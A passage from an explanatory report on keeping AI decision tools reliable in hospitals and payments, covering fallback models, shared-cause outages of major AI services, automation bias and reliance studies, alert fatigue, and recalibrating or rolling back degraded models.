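For the first two, Trustly keeps additional models, each trained without one *feature group*, a set of inputs that tend to fail together. When a group is missing, the software sends the payment to the model trained without that group. The alternative is to give the main model a guess for the missing data, as the sepsis software did with "room air". A separate model is more predictable because its developers can measure its accuracy without those inputs before anything fails. Someone or something must first recognise corrupted data, though. The paper assumes this has already happened, so its design offers little protection against silent degradation.

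If the main model is slow to answer, the software can query it again. In the paper's example, a service must reply within 300 milliseconds. If the software waits 100 milliseconds for each answer, it has time for one attempt and two retries. A longer wait makes each attempt more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them. Three failed attempts use up all 300 milliseconds, so a fallback score has to be ready by then. Trustly's engineers suggest running the fallback models in parallel with the main one, but only for large payments, because doing so for every payment would waste computing power.

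If all of these models are unavailable, a small model inside the main application takes over. It uses fewer inputs and little memory, and it works as long as the application is running.

Each step down reduces accuracy. Polleti and colleagues measure this with PR-AUC, which summarises how much fraud a model catches and how many of its alarms are correct, across all thresholds. The largest gap between the main model and a model trained without a feature group was 9.09%, and the gap between the main model and the small built-in model was 58.06%. The paper does not say whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. If they are relative, and the main model had a PR-AUC of 0.60, the other two would have about 0.55 and 0.25.

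The built-in model handles fewer than one payment in ten million, so the company loses little from the model's weakness. But it also has almost no experience of how the model performs in real use.

The paper also miscounts how many fallback models a company could need. For N feature groups it gives a maximum of N!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. In fact each group is either available or missing, which makes 2ᴺ combinations. One of these has every group and belongs to the main model, and another has none and cannot support any model. The correct maximum is

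2ᴺ − 2

Both formulas give 6 for the three groups in the paper's example, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. For ten groups the correct number is 1,022, but the factorial gives 3,628,800.

Even 1,022 models would be too many to maintain. Ten models, each using a single group, would be enough to give some answer whenever at least one group is available. The company can then add models that use larger combinations where they improve accuracy enough. If a model that uses only group C performs as well as one that uses B and C, the company should keep the C-only model, because it also works when B is missing.

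### Failures with a shared cause

A fallback helps only if it still works when the main model doesn't. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. Now suppose a tenth of each one's downtime comes from *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause takes down both at once. Both are then down about 0.11% of the time, or more than nine hours a year.

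Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Nesti and colleagues isolated the rover's two controllers so that an attack on one could not reach the other, but both still rely on distance readings from the same laser scanner. Sensors that look like independent backups may also share a clock, a power supply or training data (*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*). The invented hospital's bedside rule would have a similar weakness if nurses read the pulse and breathing rate from the electronic record that feeds the model.

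Models from different suppliers can also fail for the same reason. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports on a failure at Cloudflare, which delivers content for about a fifth of the world's websites. The failure disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude on November 18, 2025, and the downtime lasted about five and a half hours. A company that used one as a backup for the other might have lost both, although neither model had a fault.

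The cause was a small change to database permissions, which duplicated entries in a file used by Cloudflare's bot-management system and doubled the file's size (Krebs on Security, 2025). The system uses a machine-learning model to score visitors, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*, which also reports that Cloudflare at first suspected an attack.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists the companies' explanations. OpenAI named a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

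Anthropic may have been one of those partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) had reported in May that Anthropic planned to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in the city. But nobody has confirmed a link between the outages, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence. A customer choosing a backup is similarly unsure whether it could fail along with the main service, because suppliers seldom publish which data centres and networks they depend on.

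Two models from one supplier are even less independent. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a single network problem caused errors in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on March 26–27, 2026. A smaller model from the same company may be a good fallback if the larger one has a fault of its own, but not if the network connecting both to customers fails.

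A shared cause can also make the fallback less accurate without stopping it. Suppose that an epidemic degrades the hospital's model and also reduces the number of patients the bedside rule catches from 30 to r. Staff should then switch when 30(1 − p) + rp > 40 − 20p. If r is above 20, this gives

p > 10 / (r − 10)

If r is still 30, the threshold stays at 0.5. If r is 25, the threshold rises to 0.67, and if r is 20 or lower, switching never helps. Whether switching helps therefore depends on the rule's accuracy under the conditions that make the model fail, which may be well below its ordinary accuracy.

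### Backup language models

Language models from different suppliers can often accept the same written instructions, but they can respond quite differently, so switching between them may involve more than editing one setting. In the tests by Watanabe and colleagues, the cautious prompt that helped GPT-5.2 made Llama 4 Maverick less accurate on answerable questions. A hospital that wrote this prompt for GPT-5.2 and kept Llama 4 Maverick as its backup would get 38 wrong responses per 100 answerable questions during an outage, instead of 15. If many of them were needless refusals, staff would have to handle those cases themselves.

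Confidence thresholds may not transfer either. If the backup gives higher confidence scores than the main model for equally doubtful answers, a filter set for the main model will let more errors through. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists as an open problem how to test a replacement model efficiently without assuming that safety carries over between versions. Until researchers solve this, the hospital has to give the backup its own prompt and thresholds and measure its accuracy separately. It also has to repeat the tests periodically, because the supplier can change the backup while the hospital isn't using it.

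The hospital's own software should detect when the main supplier has failed, since official notices come late. Two Anthropic incident reports from February 2026, both titled *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026), show the delay. On February 4, an outage began at 16:20 UTC, the first notice appeared at 16:39, and service returned at 16:55. For February 7, Anthropic dates the first errors to 15:15, its first notice to 15:59, 44 minutes later, and the end of the incident to 16:27. Customers who waited for the notice before switching would have sat through more than half of each outage. Software that counts failed requests could switch after a few failures.

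A small model on the hospital's own computers, or a fixed rule, would avoid most of these outside causes. It would probably be less accurate than a leading supplier's model, much as Trustly's built-in model is less accurate than its main one. The hospital could use another supplier first and keep the local method for when both suppliers fail.

If an organisation has planned no fallback, its staff will probably improvise one. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security listed questions for companies to ask, including whether employees had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services. In a hospital, staff might similarly paste patients' details into whichever chatbot was still running.

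### Showing staff that service is reduced

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design an AI tool's off switch before the tool launches. Staff also need to know when someone has turned the tool off and what to do instead.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a machine should communicate when it hands control to a person. The table applies that list to a display for the invented hospital.

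| Information | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| Current state | Warning model off since 14:10. Bedside rule in use. |
| Detected hazard | The model missed 12 of the last 20 patients who deteriorated. |
| Active task | 24 patients on this ward need a score. |
| Limitations | The rule misses about 20 in 50 deteriorating patients. The model normally misses 10. |
| Available actions | Work out each score by hand. Call the emergency team about any patient who worries you. |
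| Time remaining | First scores due by 14:40. |

The survey also recommends setting explicit limits on what a reduced mode can do, so that people don't treat it as the normal service with slightly worse results. For example, if the hospital had tested its rule only on adults, the display would have to tell staff not to use the rule for children.

The display for each patient matters as much as the general notice, and "No score" is a safer entry than a blank or a zero. A blank could mean that the patient is well or that nobody has calculated a score, and an old score could stay on the screen after the model has stopped. A default number is even more dangerous. During the Cloudflare outage, according to The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage*, the company's newer software returned errors, while its older software gave every request a bot score of zero and misclassified traffic on a large scale.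 A warning system that did the same would show every patient as low-risk.

The survey recommends recording whether the person receiving control has accepted it, because a notice on a screen does not guarantee that anyone has taken over, and each side may rely on the other to act. The rover's monitor keeps the network switched off until a person acknowledges the stop. The hospital instead needs the acknowledgement to make sure that the fallback has started, since until then a ward may have neither the model nor the rule. The nurse in charge of each ward could confirm that staff are using the rule, and the system could page a named doctor if no confirmation arrived within ten minutes.

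## Whether people reject wrong advice

Until a monitor raises an alarm and a fallback takes over, the person who reads a wrong prediction is the only protection against it. At the invented hospital, a nurse might see a low score, look at the patient and call a doctor anyway. Experiments have tested how often people reject wrong advice, and whether those who do also reject good advice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

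*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a system's recommendation instead of investigating and judging independently. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from *automation complacency*, in which people wrongly assume that a system is working properly and stop watching for problems. For example, a nurse shows automation bias if she ignores her own worry because the score is low, and complacency if she skips a round because the screen shows no alerts.

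Wrong advice can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so results with a real product may differ.

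Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped.

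People also make the opposite mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. To measure the two separately, researchers record a person's answer before and after the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the usual formulas, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

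*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on each. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) measured them for 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions.

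| Situation | Occasions | Final answer right | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 1,384 | 139 | RAIR = 10% |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 569 | 487 | RSR = 86% |

After seeing the advice, the dermatologists changed 139 wrong answers to right ones and 82 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of 57 is about 1% of the 5,352 judgements, which matches the rise in accuracy that Küper reports, from about 64% to 65%. The AI was right on 79% of the images by design. The dermatologists resisted bad advice quite well, but they also missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake.

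### Liu's stress test

RAIR and RSR describe how people use advice, but not how much of their performance they keep when the advice gets worse. Liu measured this in public data from five studies with 1,074 participants. The quality of the advice changed over time in only one of the studies, and Liu used the resilience-curve formulas for that one.

In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, chose a final move and then learned how good that move was. For one group, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th puzzle.

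In puzzles 11 to 20, 0.696 of this group's final moves were good. The share fell to 0.208 in puzzles 21 to 25 and recovered to 0.328 in puzzles 26 to 30. Dividing by the baseline gives

0.208 / 0.696 ≈ 0.299 and 0.328 / 0.696 ≈ 0.471

The two periods have the same length, so preserved function is the simple average:

FR = (0.299 + 0.471) / 2 = 0.385

The players kept less than two-fifths of their earlier performance. Just after the change, they did about as well as if they had followed every suggestion. The moves they chose before seeing the suggestions showed no comparable drop. Of the 48 players whose baseline was high enough for an individual score, only four (8.3%) recovered to 90% of that baseline in the last five puzzles. The players got feedback after every move, which a nurse would not get.

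The figure somewhat overstates the harm from bad advice, because the baseline includes the benefit of good advice. A player who ignored every suggestion after the change would also have scored below the baseline. Three of the other studies avoid this problem because they let readers compare people's answers to the same question before and after wrong advice.

| Task | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after it | Change, in percentage points |
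|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching art to its period | 244 non-experts | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Classifying skin lesions | 223 dermatologists | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Planning trips | 258 online volunteers | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

In the trip-planning study, the share of right final answers after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task. Most of that difference was already present in people's first answers, before they saw the advice, because some versions were harder. Final answers alone therefore exaggerate the difference in how easily the AI misled people.

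In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42 between the two scores. The correlation was −0.61 when Liu used the change in each person's accuracy after wrong advice, which accounts for their initial accuracy. The link was weaker among the dermatologists. Many of the people in the art study who seemed resilient were probably just reluctant to change their minds. A hospital that tested its nurses only with wrong advice could therefore give its highest score to a nurse who ignores the system.

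The fifth study, *Knowing About Knowing* (Gaole He, 2023), tested a remedy by giving some of its 249 participants a tutorial showing that the AI's advice on logic problems could be wrong. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. The original paper reports that the tutorial improved reliance on the AI among people who had overrated themselves and might have harmed it among those who had underrated themselves. But Liu found that on problems where the advice was wrong, the tutorial changed the share of right final answers by about −1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −9 to +6.

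These results come from data that Liu had already inspected while developing the method, so they need confirmation in studies planned in advance. The chess players had only ten puzzles to adapt, and the art and dermatology participants each saw only five pieces of wrong advice. The smaller loss among dermatologists may be due to the task as much as to their expertise.

### When overriding improves accuracy

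Whether people should override more or less often depends on which advice they reject. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is simple. Suppose that people override n pieces of advice, of which w were wrong. Rejecting a "yes" means choosing "no", so each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Following the advice would have given n − w right answers in these cases, and overriding gives w. The gain is

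w − (n − w) = 2w − n

Overrides raise accuracy above that of the AI alone only if more than half of the overridden advice was wrong (w/n > 1/2). Cases where people followed the advice don't affect this comparison, because their final answer is the same as the AI's.

With more than two options, a larger share of the rejected advice has to be wrong for rejecting it to improve accuracy, because someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. If people who reject wrong advice then find the right answer only half the time, two-thirds of the advice they reject has to be wrong for them to be as accurate as if they had accepted it all.

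The more often people follow an AI's advice, the closer their accuracy must be to the AI's, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes. If people override 5% of the advice, their accuracy can be at most five percentage points above or below the AI's.

The condition weights all errors equally, though, which does not suit a warning system. If nurses dismissed all 200 of the healthy model's daily alarms, 160 of which are false, they would meet the condition but miss every patient the model had correctly flagged.

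Weighting the errors corrects this. With the weights used earlier for abstention, a missed patient counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. Dismissing an alarm then prevents 1 unit if the alarm is false and causes 10 if it is true, so dismissals do more good than harm only when more than 10/11, or 91%, of the dismissed alarms are false. When nurses call for help although the system is silent, their calls do more good than harm if more than 1/11, or 9%, of the patients are in danger. Even with the degraded model, whose alarms are 90% false, dismissing all of them would do slightly more harm than good.

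Acting without an alarm matters more once the model has degraded, because it raises no alarm for the 30 patients it misses. If nurses would have recognised 12 of these patients on their own, they would still act on about 8 with the average RSR that Liu found in the art study (0.67), or about 10 with the dermatologists' RSR (0.85).

### Override rates and alert fatigue

Clinicians override many alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts in one record system in 2023. That figure alone does not show whether they were careless. In two studies of prescribing alerts, reviewers judged a sample of the overrides.

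| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | 60% | 68% of 496 |
| Drugs that can harm the kidneys, in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | 78% | 29% of 289 |

If an appropriate override means that the alert was wrong for that patient, doctors in the first study made about 36 more right decisions per 100 overrides than if they had followed the alerts, and doctors in the second made about 41 fewer. The first sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so clinicians who override alerts often can still be right to do so.

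Whether a clinician is right to override an alert matters for patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, cites a study that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share for all alerts is probably higher. Still, a doctor who sees about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one has good reason to stop reading them closely, and will then miss relevant ones.

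Clinicians pay more attention to more specific alerts, but their responses still vary. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also look at the reasons for overrides, response times and patient outcomes, because an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception.

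Temporarily muting alerts is a common response to alert fatigue, but it can be worse than the fatigue. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, and the model's AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early, and muting alerts after these also silences later, useful alarms.

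Override rates also change as people get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had stopped checking them. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

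Follow-up scans suggest that radiologists were right to reject most of the flags they rejected. When a patient had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 65% of cases that the later scan showed no clot, and in 31% that it showed one. But fewer than 4% of all patients had a second scan so soon, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans. A falling override rate doesn't prove that a hospital's model is working well, because the rate would also fall if radiologists became complacent.

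### Changing how people see the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The best-known one has people decide before they see the advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The chess, art and dermatology participants had all answered first, and wrong advice still made their answers worse.

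Deciding first can also make people stick to their answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before they saw the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. Accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answers, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The method would also be slow on a ward, since judging 1,000 patients before looking at their scores would take nearly 17 hours a day at one minute per patient.

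Giving advice only on request may help. Liu cites an experiment by Nair and colleagues in which people who had asked for advice were less likely to follow it when it was misleading. But the physicians in Pakistan could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, and the errors still lowered their scores. Warning systems have a more basic problem with this approach, because they are meant to flag patients nobody has thought to ask about.

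Showing people an AI's confidence has mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people appropriately accepted confident advice more often than uncertain advice. Their decisions did not improve, because they also had difficulty with the cases the AI was unsure about. The level of detail also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking a language model's uncertainty word by word made people agree with it more. Marking uncertainty for each stated relation made them check outside sources less, perhaps because they assumed the display meant the claims had already been checked.

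A trial with 72 physicians trained in AI had a better result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that half of the recommendations from ChatGPT contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Three language models from different families supplied the rating, so the physicians were getting a second opinion as well as a display. These models had no reason to share the planted errors, but they might well share an error that ChatGPT made on its own.

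Explanations often make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with help from GPT-4o. Written explanations made them follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not change accuracy significantly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of right advice without explanations and 74.6% with them, and overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations showing similar examples raised relative AI reliance (RAIR), which measures how often people switch from a wrong first answer to right advice. The same explanations lowered relative self-reliance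 (RSR), which measures how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

Explanations can help people reject wrong advice when checking it is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The results of Cohen and colleagues fit this. They compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test. They chose the questions so that the AI answered 60% correctly. *Recovery* means rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one.

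| Task and support | Agreement with right advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

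Accuracy is 0.6 times the first figure plus 0.4 times the second. On the LSAT, where a reader can follow a written argument and spot the step that fails, the AI's explanations improved both figures. On the visual puzzles, where the reader still has to work out the pattern, recovery was lowest with an explanation, although the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only 20 people. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

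Forced pauses are another kind of forcing function. Doctors already use "diagnostic time-outs" to reconsider a case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that the most effective measures against over-reliance are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. A 30-second pause on each of the invented hospital's 200 daily alarms would take 100 minutes of staff time a day. It also wouldn't help patients who have no alarm, so a hospital might do better to spend that time on patients with low scores whom a nurse is worried about.

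### AI alone and AI with a person

If people often reject good advice and accept bad advice, the AI might do better without them. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest.

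How well a person and an AI perform together depends largely on which is better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis, by the same researchers, of 106 experiments. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In medicine, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

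Some people working with AI do better than either the person or the AI would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this can happen only when the AI is good enough to help but not so good that using it alone would be better. This range of AI ability narrows as the person and the AI rely more on the same information, because people tend to treat the AI's advice as independent evidence.

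Referring only the AI's doubtful cases to people does not guarantee that they will catch its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the AI's two best answers on questions where it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but mostly because they adopted its right answers. Cohen and colleagues, however, calculated that referral would have improved accuracy on the visual puzzles. If the AI's answer had stood whenever its probability was clearly above that of the next option, and the person's answer had stood otherwise, accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves.

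The argument for keeping a person in charge is that average accuracy is not enough to determine who should decide in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these averages come from experiments in which the AI's accuracy stays about the same throughout. An AI that is more accurate than nurses in an ordinary month may be less accurate than they would be during an epidemic, and rare events have little effect on the average.

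Suppose that the invented hospital's model, acting without nurses, catches 40 patients on a healthy day and 20 on a degraded one. Nurses who can override it catch 38 and 28. If p is the share of degraded days, the nurses do better on average only when

8p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 0.2

If the model is degraded on 2% of days, leaving the nurses out catches an average of 39.6 patients a day instead of 37.8. But during an incident that goes unnoticed for 20 days, having the nurses in charge would catch 160 more patients. A hospital that had promised to catch at least 25 patients every day would have to keep them in charge, even though it would catch about two fewer patients on each ordinary day.

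This argument assumes that nurses would catch 28 when the model degrades, and the chess players' results make that doubtful. People may be better at noticing that a whole system has gone wrong than at rejecting its individual errors. For example, nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts during the pandemic. A hospital can therefore give staff an easy way to report that the advice looks wrong in general, and have somebody check recent outcomes whenever several reports arrive.

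## Repairing a model and returning it to service

At the invented hospital, the bedside rule fails ten more patients a day than a healthy model would, and a model returned to service while still broken would fail another ten. Recovery has six steps: contain the harm, find past decisions that need review, diagnose the cause, repair it, test the repair and return the model to service.

### Containing the harm and reviewing past decisions

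Switching to the fallback rule keeps the model's bad advice away from nurses, but if another program uses the model's scores, for example to plan beds, someone has to disconnect that program too. Engineers should save the model and the inputs it received before they change anything. If a missing reading caused the failure, the database may later fill it in and hide the cause. They should also stop any automatic retraining, or the model may learn from corrupted records.

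Some missed advice still matters a week later, though a warning about the next few hours usually doesn't. For example, the Boston patients whose thyroid test reminders never appeared could still have had the test. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers whether they will rerun past patients' data on an updated model, and whether they plan to tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

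Rerunning the data also shortens the review. Suppose the invented hospital's model was degraded for five days and left 4,000 daily scores without an alarm. The repaired model flags 200 patients for each of those days, and the degraded model had already flagged 120 of them, including all 20 it correctly flagged. Staff then need to review only the other 80 a day, or 400 in total instead of 4,000, to find the 20 patients a day that the hospital missed because of the failure. They would not find the ten a day that even the healthy model misses.

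### Choosing a repair

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Missing or impossible inputs from a particular date | Fix the feed and leave the model alone |
| Bad update | The previous version does better on the same recent patients | Roll back |
| Risks too high or too low across the board | The model ranks patients as well as before, but predicts the wrong number of cases | Recalibrate |
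| New kinds of patient, or a changed relation between readings and outcome | Sound inputs, but worse ranking | Retrain |
| No repair keeps the model far enough ahead of the rule | Repeated failures, or a small advantage even when healthy | Retire the model |

To *roll back* is to restore an earlier version. This is often the quickest repair after a bad update, provided that the hospital or its supplier has kept the old version and it still accepts current data. Rolling back doesn't help when the problem comes from a change outside the software. If the neighbouring hospital closes, last year's version would be used on the same unfamiliar patients as this year's and would also catch about 20 of 50. Rolling back would not have fixed the Boston thyroid alert either. It was a fixed rule that nobody had edited, so an older copy would have searched for the same outdated drug code.

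Before rolling back an update, engineers can test whether it caused the bad predictions by running the old and new versions on data from recent patients whose outcomes they know. If only the new version does badly, the update is probably at fault. If both do badly, the cause is more likely to be the data feed or the patients.

It makes sense to retire a model that keeps failing. For the invented hospital, the break-even point is the same as for switching, so the rule alone would do better if the model spent more than half its running time degraded without anybody noticing. The break-even point is lower once the hospital counts staff time for monitoring and repairs.

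### Recalibration

*Recalibration* adjusts the probabilities that a model gives without changing the order in which it ranks patients. Suppose that the share of patients who deteriorate rises from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes. Those who deteriorate have the same kinds of readings as before, and so do those who stay well. Statisticians call this *label shift*. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a patient with readings x are

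P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)]

The first factor on the right stays the same, so every patient's odds rise in proportion to the second:

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.11

A prediction of 20% has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 2.11 gives odds of about 0.53, which is a probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35%. An alarm set at 20% will now sound for patients to whom the uncorrected model gives 10.6% or more. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) credits this kind of correction to papers by Saerens and colleagues in 2002 and Lipton and colleagues in 2018.

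The correction is wrong if the rate doubled because sicker patients arrived. The model already uses their readings to predict higher risks, so raising the odds again would count the change twice. The correction is also wrong if the risk rose only for some patients, such as those with a new infection, or if staff merely started recording more cases.

Comparing the average prediction with the observed rate helps tell these situations apart. If sicker patients explain the whole rise, the uncorrected predictions should already average about 10%. With label shift, their average will be lower than the observed rate. For example, if the model gave an average of 24% to patients who deteriorated and 4% to the rest, its average prediction would rise only from 5% to 6%.

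On real data, the base-rate formula can even adjust predictions in the wrong direction. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The share of students reporting a suicide attempt in the past year, the outcome the score predicted, rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 9.5% in 2023, so the formula would have raised everyone's odds by about 12%. But the score was overestimating the risk in 2023, and the odds needed to fall by about 14%. Students' answers to the other questions had shifted towards higher risk, while the risk associated with any given set of answers had fallen.

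It is safer to estimate the correction from recent outcomes. The usual formula is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

*Intercept recalibration* keeps b at 1 and estimates only a, which would be about 0.75 in the example above. Estimating b, the *slope*, also corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. *Refitting* re-estimates all the model's settings. Ma and colleagues compared the three methods 50 times on each later survey. The table shows how often each method met the study's standard for close calibration when it used 1,000 new outcomes.

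| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

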